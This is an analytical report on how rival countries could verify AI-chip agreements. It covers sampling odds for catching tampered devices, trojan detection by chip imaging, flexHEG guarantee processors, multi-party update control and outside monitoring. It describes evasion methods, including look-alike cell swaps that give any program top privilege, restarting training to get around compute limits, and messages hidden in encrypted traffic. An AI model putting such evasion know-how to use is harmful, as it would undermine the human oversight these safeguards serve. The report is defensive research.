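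Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together, "though it requires a great deal of work". Luke, who worked at an American weapons laboratory, also thought the project had taken much too long. Many of the people involved were replaced over the years, which caused further delays. MacArthur and colleagues wrote more cautiously that AVNG had explored some of the problems of joint development but was not a full example of it. AVNG is therefore encouraging evidence about cooperation between engineers, but weak evidence that the result would have satisfied either government.

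### Choosing units at random

Joint design doesn't stop the host from building something different from what the two sides agreed. MacArthur and colleagues would deal with this by making several copies and letting the inspector choose among them:

1. The two sides develop the device together and produce several identical copies.
2. The host examines every copy and certifies that it will not leak secrets.
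3. The inspector randomly picks one copy for the inspection and one or more to take home. The rest become spares under a joint seal.
4. At home, the inspector's experts take their copies apart and compare them with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the chosen device on site and then use it to measure the warhead.

The host can accept this because the copies that leave the country have never been near a warhead. The inspector benefits because the host must decide which copies to alter before knowing which one will measure the warhead.

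Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and dismantles one. If the host alters all ten, the inspector is certain to find out. If the host alters only one, there is just a 10% chance that it will be the one in use. The host cheats successfully only if the copy in use is altered and the dismantled copy is clean. With k altered copies, the chance of this is

(k/10) × ((10 − k)/9).

The host does best by altering five copies, which gives a 28% chance of success and a 50% chance that the inspector dismantles an altered copy. If the inspector dismantles three copies instead of one, the host's best chance of success falls to 13%. Those odds might well deter a government that would suffer badly from exposure.

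*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, warned against treating random selection as a cure-all. The inspector still has to examine a device thoroughly, but can do so at home with plenty of time and better equipment. The inspector also has to make sure that nobody changes either copy after the choice, which is hard when one of them is in a guarded building deep inside the host's country. The paper suggested building detectors from small modules, which are easier to transport and cheaper to duplicate, though very small parts are also easier to lose track of.

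On-site tests can add some assurance without opening the device. In differential fuzz testing, an inspector feeds many varied inputs to a device and looks for behaviour that differs from a trusted device's. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applied the idea to a gamma-ray detector similar to one that has measured American nuclear weapons. Such a test could reveal crude tampering, but a trojan can be designed to activate only on a rare input. If the trigger were one 64-bit number, an inspector trying a billion numbers a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

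### How many units to examine

The same reasoning works for a large stock of devices. Let f be the share that someone has altered and m the number that an inspector picks at random and examines perfectly. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − f)^m. The chance of catching at least one altered device is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Share of units altered | Chance of catching one by examining 30 | Units to examine for a 95% chance |
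|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, an inspector must examine about 3/f devices, where f is the fraction altered. The size of the stock hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so if 1% of devices are altered, 299 examinations are about as informative for a stock of 100,000 as for a million. In a small stock, the chance of detection is slightly higher than the formula gives, because each clean device the inspector removes raises the fraction of altered devices among those left.

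The inspector has to decide how many altered devices would do serious harm. Even a small sample is very likely to expose a cheater who needs to alter a tenth of the stock. But if one altered device in a thousand is enough, the cheater will usually escape, and examining enough devices to prevent this may cost more than the stock is worth, particularly if the examination destroys them.

The formula also assumes that the examination always recognises an altered device. If the examination can't detect a certain kind of change, finding nothing in 299 devices is no evidence that the stock is free of it, because the inspector would find nothing even if every device had been changed that way.

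Suppose a method can detect half of the kinds of change that a cheater might make. The cheater will probably make the same change in every altered device, so the method will be able to detect either all of them or none. Examining 30 devices when 10% have been altered has a 96% chance of catching the cheating if the method can detect the change, and no chance if it can't. The overall chance is therefore 48%, and examining more devices can't raise it above 50%. If the cheater knows which changes the method misses, they will choose one of those, and the chance falls to zero.

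### A measuring device with a 1970s processor

It is easier to see every possible change in a very simple device. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Earlier information barriers used much more complex hardware, including processors that ran versions of Windows or Linux.

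The researchers chose the 6502, an old chip, for three reasons. It has so little computing power that hiding extra functions in its software would be extremely difficult. Its designers are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor forty years earlier for use against a device nobody had yet imagined. And enthusiasts have studied the chip closely, photographing its circuits, drawing a complete diagram and building a large working replica from individual transistors.

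The device compares a warhead with a template, a reading taken earlier from an object that both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in group i for the new object and Tᵢ is the count for the template. A small total means that the two objects match, and a large one means that they differ. The countries would have to negotiate the dividing line, because even genuine warheads vary a little with age and manufacture.

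Kütt and Glaser tested the device with laboratory sources instead of warheads. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium-137 source added. The two sets of results were clearly separate. The program was about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of text, so an inspector could realistically read all of it.

This is good evidence that an old processor can do the job, but it doesn't show whether a suspicious government could trust a particular copy of the chip. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that the 6502 is so simple that building a backdoor into it would basically be impossible. That is true of the original design, but factories still make the chip, and a hostile factory could put something else in the same package. With the manufacturing process used for Nvidia's H100, a factory could fit about 1.6 billion transistors into the original chip's area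 of 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, more than enough to imitate a 6502 and hide a second computer beside it.

Kütt and Glaser recognised this difficulty and planned to study ways to prove a chip's age or to compare it with the known design using X-ray microscopy. Their prototype also contains newer parts, including a bought-in high-voltage supply and a chip that turns the detector's signals into numbers. An inspector would have to check those as carefully as the processor. The template is another weakness because it contains secrets that the host must store safely between inspections.

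Some researchers want to rely less on electronics to keep the secret. In a method developed at MIT, a beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead and strikes a foil, whose atoms then give off photons of their own. The foil's make-up affects the measurement, so a host who keeps that make-up secret can disguise the warhead's contents before the signal reaches the detector. The inspector must still trust the detector itself. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya proposes a different approach for monitoring AI chips, in which each side uses a processor it trusts and watches the other's through simple optical splitters.

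### Comparing real chips with their designs

Modern chips have far too many transistors for an inspector to check one at a time. At one transistor per second, checking the 6502 processor would take 71 minutes, and checking the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take about 2,500 years. Chip security researchers have therefore tried to automate inspection.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, ran one of the most realistic public tests. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, names that roughly indicate feature size). One team member had designed the chips and still had the design files. Because the team could not add trojans to finished chips, this person altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The rest of the team then had to find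 the differences between the chips and the files without being told where they were.

Designers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Each altered file differed from its chip in ten places. In four places, the file showed empty filler where the chip had a working cell, and in the other six it listed the wrong type of cell. The 40 changes across all the files affected about 0.001% of the cells.

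The researchers examined each chip as follows:

1. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer of circuitry was visible.
2. They took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and joined them together.
3. They lined up the combined picture with the design file and cut out an image of every cell.
4. Software looked for working cells where the file showed filler, and compared every other cell with an example of the type it was supposed to be.
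5. People then had to review the cells that the software flagged.

| Chip generation | Cells | Planted changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Puschner and colleagues thought a better microscope and software would improve detection, and that the method could work on large chips if the images were good enough.

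In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out whether picture quality was really the problem. They compared the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell into one clean pattern to remove the effect of dust and blur.

Their software found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier team had missed. It reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, it misidentified bright specks as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, up from six. The researchers recommend using both methods.

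### Changes that imaging misses

The perfect score offers limited reassurance because the original team chose its changes at random, whereas a skilled attacker would pick replacement cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues found cells with different functions but identical via patterns in three of the four chip generations, and very similar patterns in the fourth. The 28-nanometre chip had the most identical pairs, with five. In most of the closest pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

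To show why this matters, the researchers swapped a handful of such cells in the design of a small open-source processor. The altered processor treated every program as if it had the highest privilege level, so any program could read secrets meant only for the operating system. The researchers did not manufacture the chip, but its cells came from the same families as those in the pictures, and pictures of that kind would not have revealed the swaps.

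Better microscopes of the same type would not solve this, because two identical patterns look the same even in perfect pictures. The researchers' remedy is to design the chip without the nine types of cell that belong to the identical pairs. If an attacker then swapped one of those cells into the design, it would look different from the cell that was supposed to be there. In a test on the 28-nanometre design, leaving out the nine types increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. But only the designer can make this change, and only before manufacture, so it can't help a buyer who is worried about chips already on sale.

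A second kind of change affects dopants, the small amounts of other elements that factories add to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Changing them could alter what a circuit does while leaving its outline the same. Special microscope techniques can reveal this in principle, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* leaves such attacks out because examining a whole chip that way would be expensive and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) likewise called such inspection extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs.

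That paper also describes the limits of side-channel analysis, which looks for a trojan through its effect on things such as a chip's power use. The method doesn't damage the chip, but it typically misses trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. Even at the better end of that range, a trojan of up to 8 million transistors could escape notice on a chip with 80 billion, which is enough for nearly 1,900 copies of the 6502. Designers can add circuits that watch for tampering, but a factory that can insert a trojan can also disable those circuits.

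Both microscope studies assumed that the designer was honest and the factory was not, so they left out the most important threat for a foreign buyer, a trojan in the design itself. If Nvidia had put a hidden function in its own design files, a chip that matched them would contain the function too. Imaging could help Nvidia check TSMC's work, but a Chinese laboratory that distrusted Nvidia would also need the design files and experts able to understand them. Without the files, the laboratory could still compare chips with each other, which might reveal a change in some of them but not one that Nvidia had made in all of them.

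Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that trojans are harder to insert. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) reports a contest on designs for a 7-nanometre process, much closer to that of current AI chips. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to protect the layouts, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the best-protected layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest used only design files, so it doesn't show whether an inspector with a microscope would have found the trojans.

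### How much larger AI chips are

The areas that Puschner and colleagues examined ranged from about 1 to 2.1 square millimetres. Nvidia lists the H100 at 814 square millimetres, about 390 times the largest of those areas and 850 times the smallest. Blackwell chips combine two pieces of silicon, each about as large as an H100. The H100 and Blackwell chips also have much finer features than the 28-nanometre chip on which the team missed three changes.

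The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours to photograph. At the same speed, a single microscope would need about three and a half years for an H100. The H100 would probably also need sharper pictures, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the time to 14 years. A government could finish in less than four months with 50 microscopes, and machines made specially for photographing chips might be faster. But this would check only one chip, and would destroy it. The government would have to examine 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one if 1% had been altered, which would take more than 4,000 years of microscope time.

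People would also have to review the false alarms. If the improved software raised them at the same rate per square millimetre as on the 28-nanometre chip, it would raise about 77,000 on an H100. At one minute each, one person would need about 32 working weeks to check them. The true number could be much higher, because an H100 has more cells per square millimetre.

These estimates assume that costs grow in proportion to area and that the methods work on such fine features, which nobody has shown publicly. X-ray imaging can produce detailed three-dimensional pictures without destroying the chip, but so far it has needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Infrared imaging works through the back of an intact chip but is too coarse to show the smallest features. An inspector would have a much better chance with a small separate chip, made on an older process from cells that all look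 different, than with the AI chip itself.

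## Proposals for open, jointly audited AI chip safeguards

The most detailed plan for a safeguard that rival countries could both trust is flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer would seal an ordinary AI chip in a protective case with a second, much simpler processor whose design anyone could read. The plan relies on the second processor because a small, simple chip is far easier to check than a modern AI chip. The paper is the first of three that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned, and it develops an idea by co-author David Dalrymple. Petrie and Aarne had both worked on chips that need a licence to run. FlexHEG can include such a licence, but other countries could inspect the hardware and share control over its rules.

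### A second processor in a sealed case

The second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, checks what the AI chip is doing and signs statements about it. In some versions it can also block work that breaks a rule. It can be simpler and slower than an AI chip, so its designers could publish everything about it without revealing how Nvidia makes fast chips.

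The case, or secure enclosure, surrounds both processors and the AI chip's memory. Sensors in its walls, such as a mesh of fine wires, detect anyone cutting or drilling through. The device then erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements that others would accept. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely and use them as a kill switch.

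If a device only reports, tampering only needs to leave visible marks, because inspectors can find them and demand an explanation. A device that enforces a rule needs a destructive response to tampering. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could cut out the guarantee processor and keep using the AI chip.

The enclosure is probably the weakest part of the plan. Petrie and Aarne (2025) judge in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that national governments could probably break the best available enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such hardware, and these protect small encryption processors. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure would have to let out without leaving a gap for a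 probe.

### What the guarantee processor sees

A guarantee processor could monitor the AI chip's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power use. An early prototype uses power readings, which are hard to fake without physically changing the hardware but give only a rough idea of what the chip is computing.

Stronger evidence could come from routing everything that enters or leaves the AI chip through the guarantee processor, a layout that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The processor could then detect which chips exchange data. This matters because a chip in a huge training run, viewed alone, looks much like any other chip multiplying numbers. The guarantee processor would not need information about the AI chip's internal workings. The most practical way to add an interlock to existing servers may be to replace the network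 card that connects each server to the rest of the data centre, as Amazon already does with cards of its own design.

However, a network card gives only a limited view of the chip's activity. For an H100, it handles up to about 128 gigabytes a second, roughly 4% of what the chip exchanges with its own memory. The guarantee processor could also read that memory directly, but the readings would pass through other components that a dishonest owner might alter. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processor recompute a small random portion of the AI chip's results and compare the answers. They would like it to be about as fast as one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell chip for this task.

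Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The guarantee processors could check this as follows:

1. At start-up, each guarantee processor picks a new identification number and sets a counter to zero.
2. It counts the operations that its AI chip performs.
3. Whenever the AI chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every identification number it knows about, with the latest count for each.
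4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each number.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the list and signs a statement that the total was below the limit.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents operations from being counted twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more, a single running total would stand at 3,000. When the second chip sends its result back, the first chip would add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. A list of the counts for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. The final statement need not reveal the exact total, the model or the training data.

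A company could try to get around the limit by training a model up to it, saving the model outside the system and reloading it as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect large inputs, or that the device delay them for a few months. They estimate that with a three-month delay, a company that kept restarting would need at least 30 months to reach ten times the limit. An honest company would also have to accept the inspection or the delay, so the scheme is less private in practice than it appears from the short final statement.

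### Reports, rules and the owner's consent

Owners could use flexHEG devices only for reporting. The device would sign a statement, and the owner would decide whether to send it. A country that refused to send it might face suspicion or sanctions, but its chips would keep working. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could enforce a set of rules by blocking any job that broke them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that the reporting version gives governments no new power to restrict chips. That is true of the device, but a government or supplier can still pressure an owner to report. A large country can exercise its right to refuse much more easily than a company that needs to buy more chips.

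Consent also requires that owners know what they are sending. They could easily read a short signed statement. But the guarantee processors would also encrypt the traffic between enclosures, partly to stop anyone from stealing a model or falsifying records in transit. The owner could not read that traffic, so someone could easily hide a message in it. A cautious owner could keep all of it inside the data centre and let only readable statements out.

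Dalrymple's original vision required no reports. Chips would enforce an agreed set of rules without contacting anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could introduce surveillance. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least at first. A chip can't distinguish someone who wants to repair a software flaw from someone who wants to exploit it. The enclosures will need occasional inspections until they have a long record of resisting attack, and inspectors need a list of owners and locations. Limiting future updates would require permanent code that could recognise a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" in any later rule.

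The paper recommends the reporting version, without compulsory updates, because it best keeps to the spirit of the original idea. This is probably the most important design choice for a buyer who fears overreach.

### Updates that several countries must approve

FlexHEG firmware would need updates, and whoever controlled the updates would control the device. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Important changes could require more signatures than minor ones.

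Suppose five governments share the power to approve updates, and any four can approve one. Because an update can change the list of approvers, four governments could vote to remove the fifth. They could also approve a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in the fifth country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto, and suggest that smaller countries could form a group with one shared vote. A veto would protect China much better than Foster's plan to share licensing keys among six democracies.

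If updates are compulsory, a veto could also shut down chips. Each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a newer version would lock, which would force owners to update. If the United States, China and the European Union all had to sign each new version, and their talks broke down 30 days before the current one expired, every chip under the agreement would stop working a month later. A country that had secretly found a way around the safeguards on its own chips could refuse to sign to disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

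Aarne and Petrie would reduce this danger by requiring fewer signatures to extend the old rules than to introduce new ones. With three approvers, each possible threshold has a drawback:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Main danger |
|---|---|
| One | A country could publicly approve stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres |
| Two | Two countries could refuse together in order to extract concessions from the third |
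| Three | Any country could stop everyone's chips by refusing |

The secret extension would be harder to carry out if each country kept its signing key in a device that numbered every signature, but nobody has worked out the details. A permanent minimum set of rules would also help by allowing small jobs even after the main rules expired. However, if those minimum rules had a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

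Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention a gentler arrangement in which the inspected country would issue its own licences from a small set of chips known to the inspectors. The inspectors could monitor all communication with those chips, so they would learn about every licence, but they could not refuse one. This would help to reveal undeclared data centres without letting a rival shut off the country's chips, as a single foreign issuer could. The country would still need well-protected spares, because an enemy could cut off its licences by destroying all the issuing chips.

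### Matching the remedies to the fears

FlexHEG combines several remedies that people could also apply separately to other enforcement features. None of them answers all four fears.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published designs | Concealment, and accidental flaws that could allow a break-in | Concealment in the manufactured chip; overreach; exemption |
| Updates that need several parties' consent | Overreach, and break-in with a single stolen key | Overreach by approvers who act together; concealment in the original device |
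| Processors from independent makers | Concealment by any one maker | Break-in through a flaw in the shared specification; exemption |
| Random teardown | Concealment during manufacture | Concealment that the examination misses; overreach |
| Reports only with the owner's knowledge | Overreach through surveillance | Overreach through pressure to consent; concealment in encrypted traffic |
| The same safeguards in the designer's own chips | Exemption | Exemption through undeclared chips; overreach against countries with no vote |

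Applying the same rules to every country could discourage backdoors as well as make the rules fair. Crypto AG's owners could weaken its machines without endangering themselves because the weak versions went to other countries. A government whose own data centres relied on the same guarantee processor as its rival's would have a strong reason to keep weaknesses out of it. To strengthen this protection, Aarne and Petrie propose distributing finished devices among customers at random, so that nobody could target one country with an altered batch.

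But a country that can manufacture AI chips can make some without a guarantee processor, and millions of ordinary chips already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chips, data centres and chip factories and inspecting them at random, while intelligence agencies look for anything undeclared. The remaining uncertainty would favour countries with their own chip industries over those that import every chip.

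The likely path to flexHEG could also undermine equal treatment. Petrie and colleagues sketch a sequence in which companies first develop better security for commercial reasons, American export rules then require it in data centres in less trusted countries, and rival governments negotiate a shared system only later. Foreign buyers would first encounter the technology as something the United States had imposed on them, and persuading them afterwards that it was neutral might be hard.

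Binding commitments might be a better start. An owner would voluntarily lock some chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and other parties could verify the lock. Two countries could take turns, each locking a few thousand more chips after the other had done so. Neither would have to lock all its chips before the other locked any, and either could stop if the other did.

### From a published design to a trusted device

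People can't always tell from reading a design whether its designers deliberately weakened it. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which had public specifications. They would accept an existing design for the processor's circuits and software if experts from each side could question every choice. For the processor's protective enclosure, they favour a new joint design because the science of physical protection is less mature and subtle weaknesses are harder to spot.

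Publishing the design also helps attackers somewhat, and the makers of the top-rated enclosures reveal little about how their products work. In discussing how to oversee production, Aarne and Petrie argue that the most dangerous attackers are the participating governments, which would know the details anyway, so publication mainly helps independent experts. This argument is convincing for a treaty between great powers but less so for catching smugglers, who might learn something useful from published drawings that they could never have obtained themselves.

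Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle if the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, because Nvidia could keep its chip closed and provide only enough information to connect the two. Putting both on the same silicon would make the guarantee processor harder to remove or deceive, but also harder for outsiders to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of a clearly separated block within the larger chip, though Nvidia would still control everything around it.

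Aarne and Petrie imagine an international body running the chip factory, with staff from each major bloc on site. It would set the machines to produce only the approved design and have a different organisation test the finished chips. It would also take roughly 1 device in 1,000 for closer examination, which would give inspectors a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. The host country could still expel the inspectors or seize the factory. Choosing a factory would also be a political problem, because TSMC, the most experienced contractor, is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

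Rivals who can't agree on one factory could each make their own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both and would lock if their outputs differed. Neither an American nor a Chinese processor could secretly sign a false statement, because the other's output would not match. But either processor could stop the AI chip by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so each side would gain a possible kill switch. With three processors and a majority vote, one rogue processor could not stop the chip, but two makers working together could control it. The best number of processors depends on whether a buyer fears false statements or a shutdown more.

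Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each side build the enclosures for the other side's chips. Each side would want the enclosures it builds to be strong, because they are meant to stop the other side from cheating. Aarne and Petrie would not have each side build the other's guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in it could let the builder shut down its rival's chips.

The closed AI chip remains a problem in all these designs. An interlock could make it harder to send a command to a hidden function or get stolen data out, because all data and commands would have to pass through the guarantee processor. But an interlock could not stop a timer inside the AI chip from disabling the chip on a certain date, or recognise every secret message hidden in ordinary-looking results. FlexHEG would therefore let a Chinese buyer check the enforcement feature much more thoroughly than the Nvidia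 chip it governs.

Cooperation has support in China, at least in general terms. Petrie and colleagues quote a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, which said that humanity "again needs to coordinate", as it did to avoid nuclear war. It doesn't mention chips in that passage, so it is weak evidence that Chinese engineers would accept flexHEG. But Chinese engineers would have expertise to contribute. According to Baker and colleagues, Huawei is among the companies that have developed or announced protected computing modes for AI chips. A guarantee processor also doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing process, so a Chinese factory could probably make one. Domestic production might appeal to a government that wants to support its own chip industry, whereas a finished American design would not.

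### Watching the chip from outside

For a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find out how countries could check each other's large AI projects. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating by itself. The first uses security features inside the AI chip. Two others use separate devices to monitor chips from outside, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

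Features inside the chip offer the clearest view, because the chip can record its own code and data. But Baker and colleagues conclude that these features have "severe, unsolved" security problems. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware protections of leading companies. Chip designers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security, and most do not appear to have leading outside experts try to break their designs. Nobody can repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

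An inspecting country may also distrust the companies that designed and made the chips. Baker and colleagues think extensive design disclosure and hardware checks might solve this, but Nvidia would have to reveal far more than it does now. Their assessment supports both sides of the dispute over backdoors, since China has good reason not to rely on security features in American chips and the United States has good reason to doubt that those features would stop a determined Chinese owner.

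One alternative is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues treat flexHEG as a type of network tap. Both countries would examine the tap before installing it. It could work with existing AI chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware beside them.

Another option is to measure physical quantities such as power use. The owner would declare each job, and separate computers trusted by both sides would rerun parts of it to check the declaration. Inspectors would compare the total computing in the verified jobs with the data centre's capacity. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verified jobs accounted for 6.9 million, the owner would have to explain the other 300,000, enough to run about 400 chips secretly for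 the month.

Outside devices of this kind have a large advantage for an owner who fears overreach, because a power meter or a tap that only copies data cannot switch off a chip. However, a tap could copy valuable secrets, including parts of an AI model, so the owner would fear break-ins at the tap and the computers that analyse its data instead of at the chip. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but expect countries could cheat both the built-in and the outside systems until much more research is done.

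In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour an even simpler method for the near future. Inspectors would arrange chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could run finished AI models that handle text, but they could not easily combine to train a large new one. This resembles the fixed sets that Kulp and colleagues proposed, but it would use ordinary network equipment and security cameras. Nobody would have to add a feature to the chip or see the owner's code. However, the owner would have to accept foreign cameras and inspectors, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the limit useless.

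### How long the safeguards would take

Estimates depend mainly on whether engineers can add the safeguard to existing servers or have to wait for new AI chips.

| Approach | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between groups of existing chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure added beside an AI chip | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
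| FlexHEG from an outside research team, if it fits existing hardware easily | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Equivalent security built into new AI chips | 3–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips with built-in safeguards replacing older ones in the most advanced AI work | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

The last estimate is longer because it includes the time that older chips stay useful. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

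The estimates for developing flexHEG are rough guesses from 2024 and 2025 that assume a serious effort. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years of work to design the guarantee processor. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI developers use different chips and connect them in different ways, so a safeguard has to adapt to many kinds of data centre.

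Building political trust could easily take longer than the engineering. Huawei and its British inspectors needed eight years to verify their first few software builds, even though they were mostly cooperating. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so two governments in a hurry could start with inspectors and cameras and add guarantee processors later. That would work only if each government let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

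### Proofs about code and proofs about silicon

Published code protects buyers only if somebody has the time and skill to check it. The most thorough method is formal verification, which produces a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. Formal verification has long required too much labor for most software. Verifying the core of seL4, a small operating system that Aarne and Petrie mention as a model for open security projects, took 20 person-years.

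AI could make the code and the proofs cheaper to produce. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will reduce the cost of keeping flexHEG's checking software up to date. They also imagine using AI to develop that software, while other AIs use at least as much computing power to look for flaws in it.

Between countries that distrust each other, a formal proof would be more convincing than an AI's opinion, because nobody would have to trust the proof's author. A Chinese laboratory could use its own proof checker to verify a proof written by an American AI. This requires both the code and the proof to be public. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of the security code on its chips, but if outsiders can't check the proof, it reassures them little more than the company's denial of backdoors.

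The value of a proof also depends on the property it covers. A proof that the firmware can never crash with a memory error would help against break-ins, because attackers often exploit memory errors. It would do very little against a hidden backdoor, because a command that accepts a secret password can work without causing memory errors.

To rule out hidden commands, a proof would have to describe what the device is supposed to do and show that it does nothing else. Even a simple rule can be hard to state correctly. Petrie and Aarne give a short sample program that accepts an update once k different names on an approved list have signed it. An AI could probably prove that the program does exactly this. But if one government had put two keys on the list under different names, the program would count that government twice, and the proof would still be correct. The program also doesn't check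 whether an update is older than the installed version, which Petrie and Aarne leave to a separate protection. People from both countries would still have to agree on which properties to prove and look for gaps between those properties.

Inspectors who have a proof about source code must also confirm that the firmware installed in the device came from that code, which is practical if the designers make their builds repeatable. They can use similar mathematical methods on the chip's logical design, a description of its circuits that engineers write much like software. They then need physical evidence that the factory made those circuits and added nothing else.

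AI could help compare microscope images with the design, a task that Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. But someone would still have to take chips apart. Aarne and Petrie add that an enclosure's physical defences are much harder to verify mathematically than software.

Proofs that take less work to produce would help most with updates. A chip's firmware, unlike its circuits, can change many times after sale, and British inspectors struggled to keep up with Huawei's new versions. If AI could quickly produce a new proof for each release, governments that shared control of updates could check the proof before signing the release, and owners would get urgent security fixes sooner.
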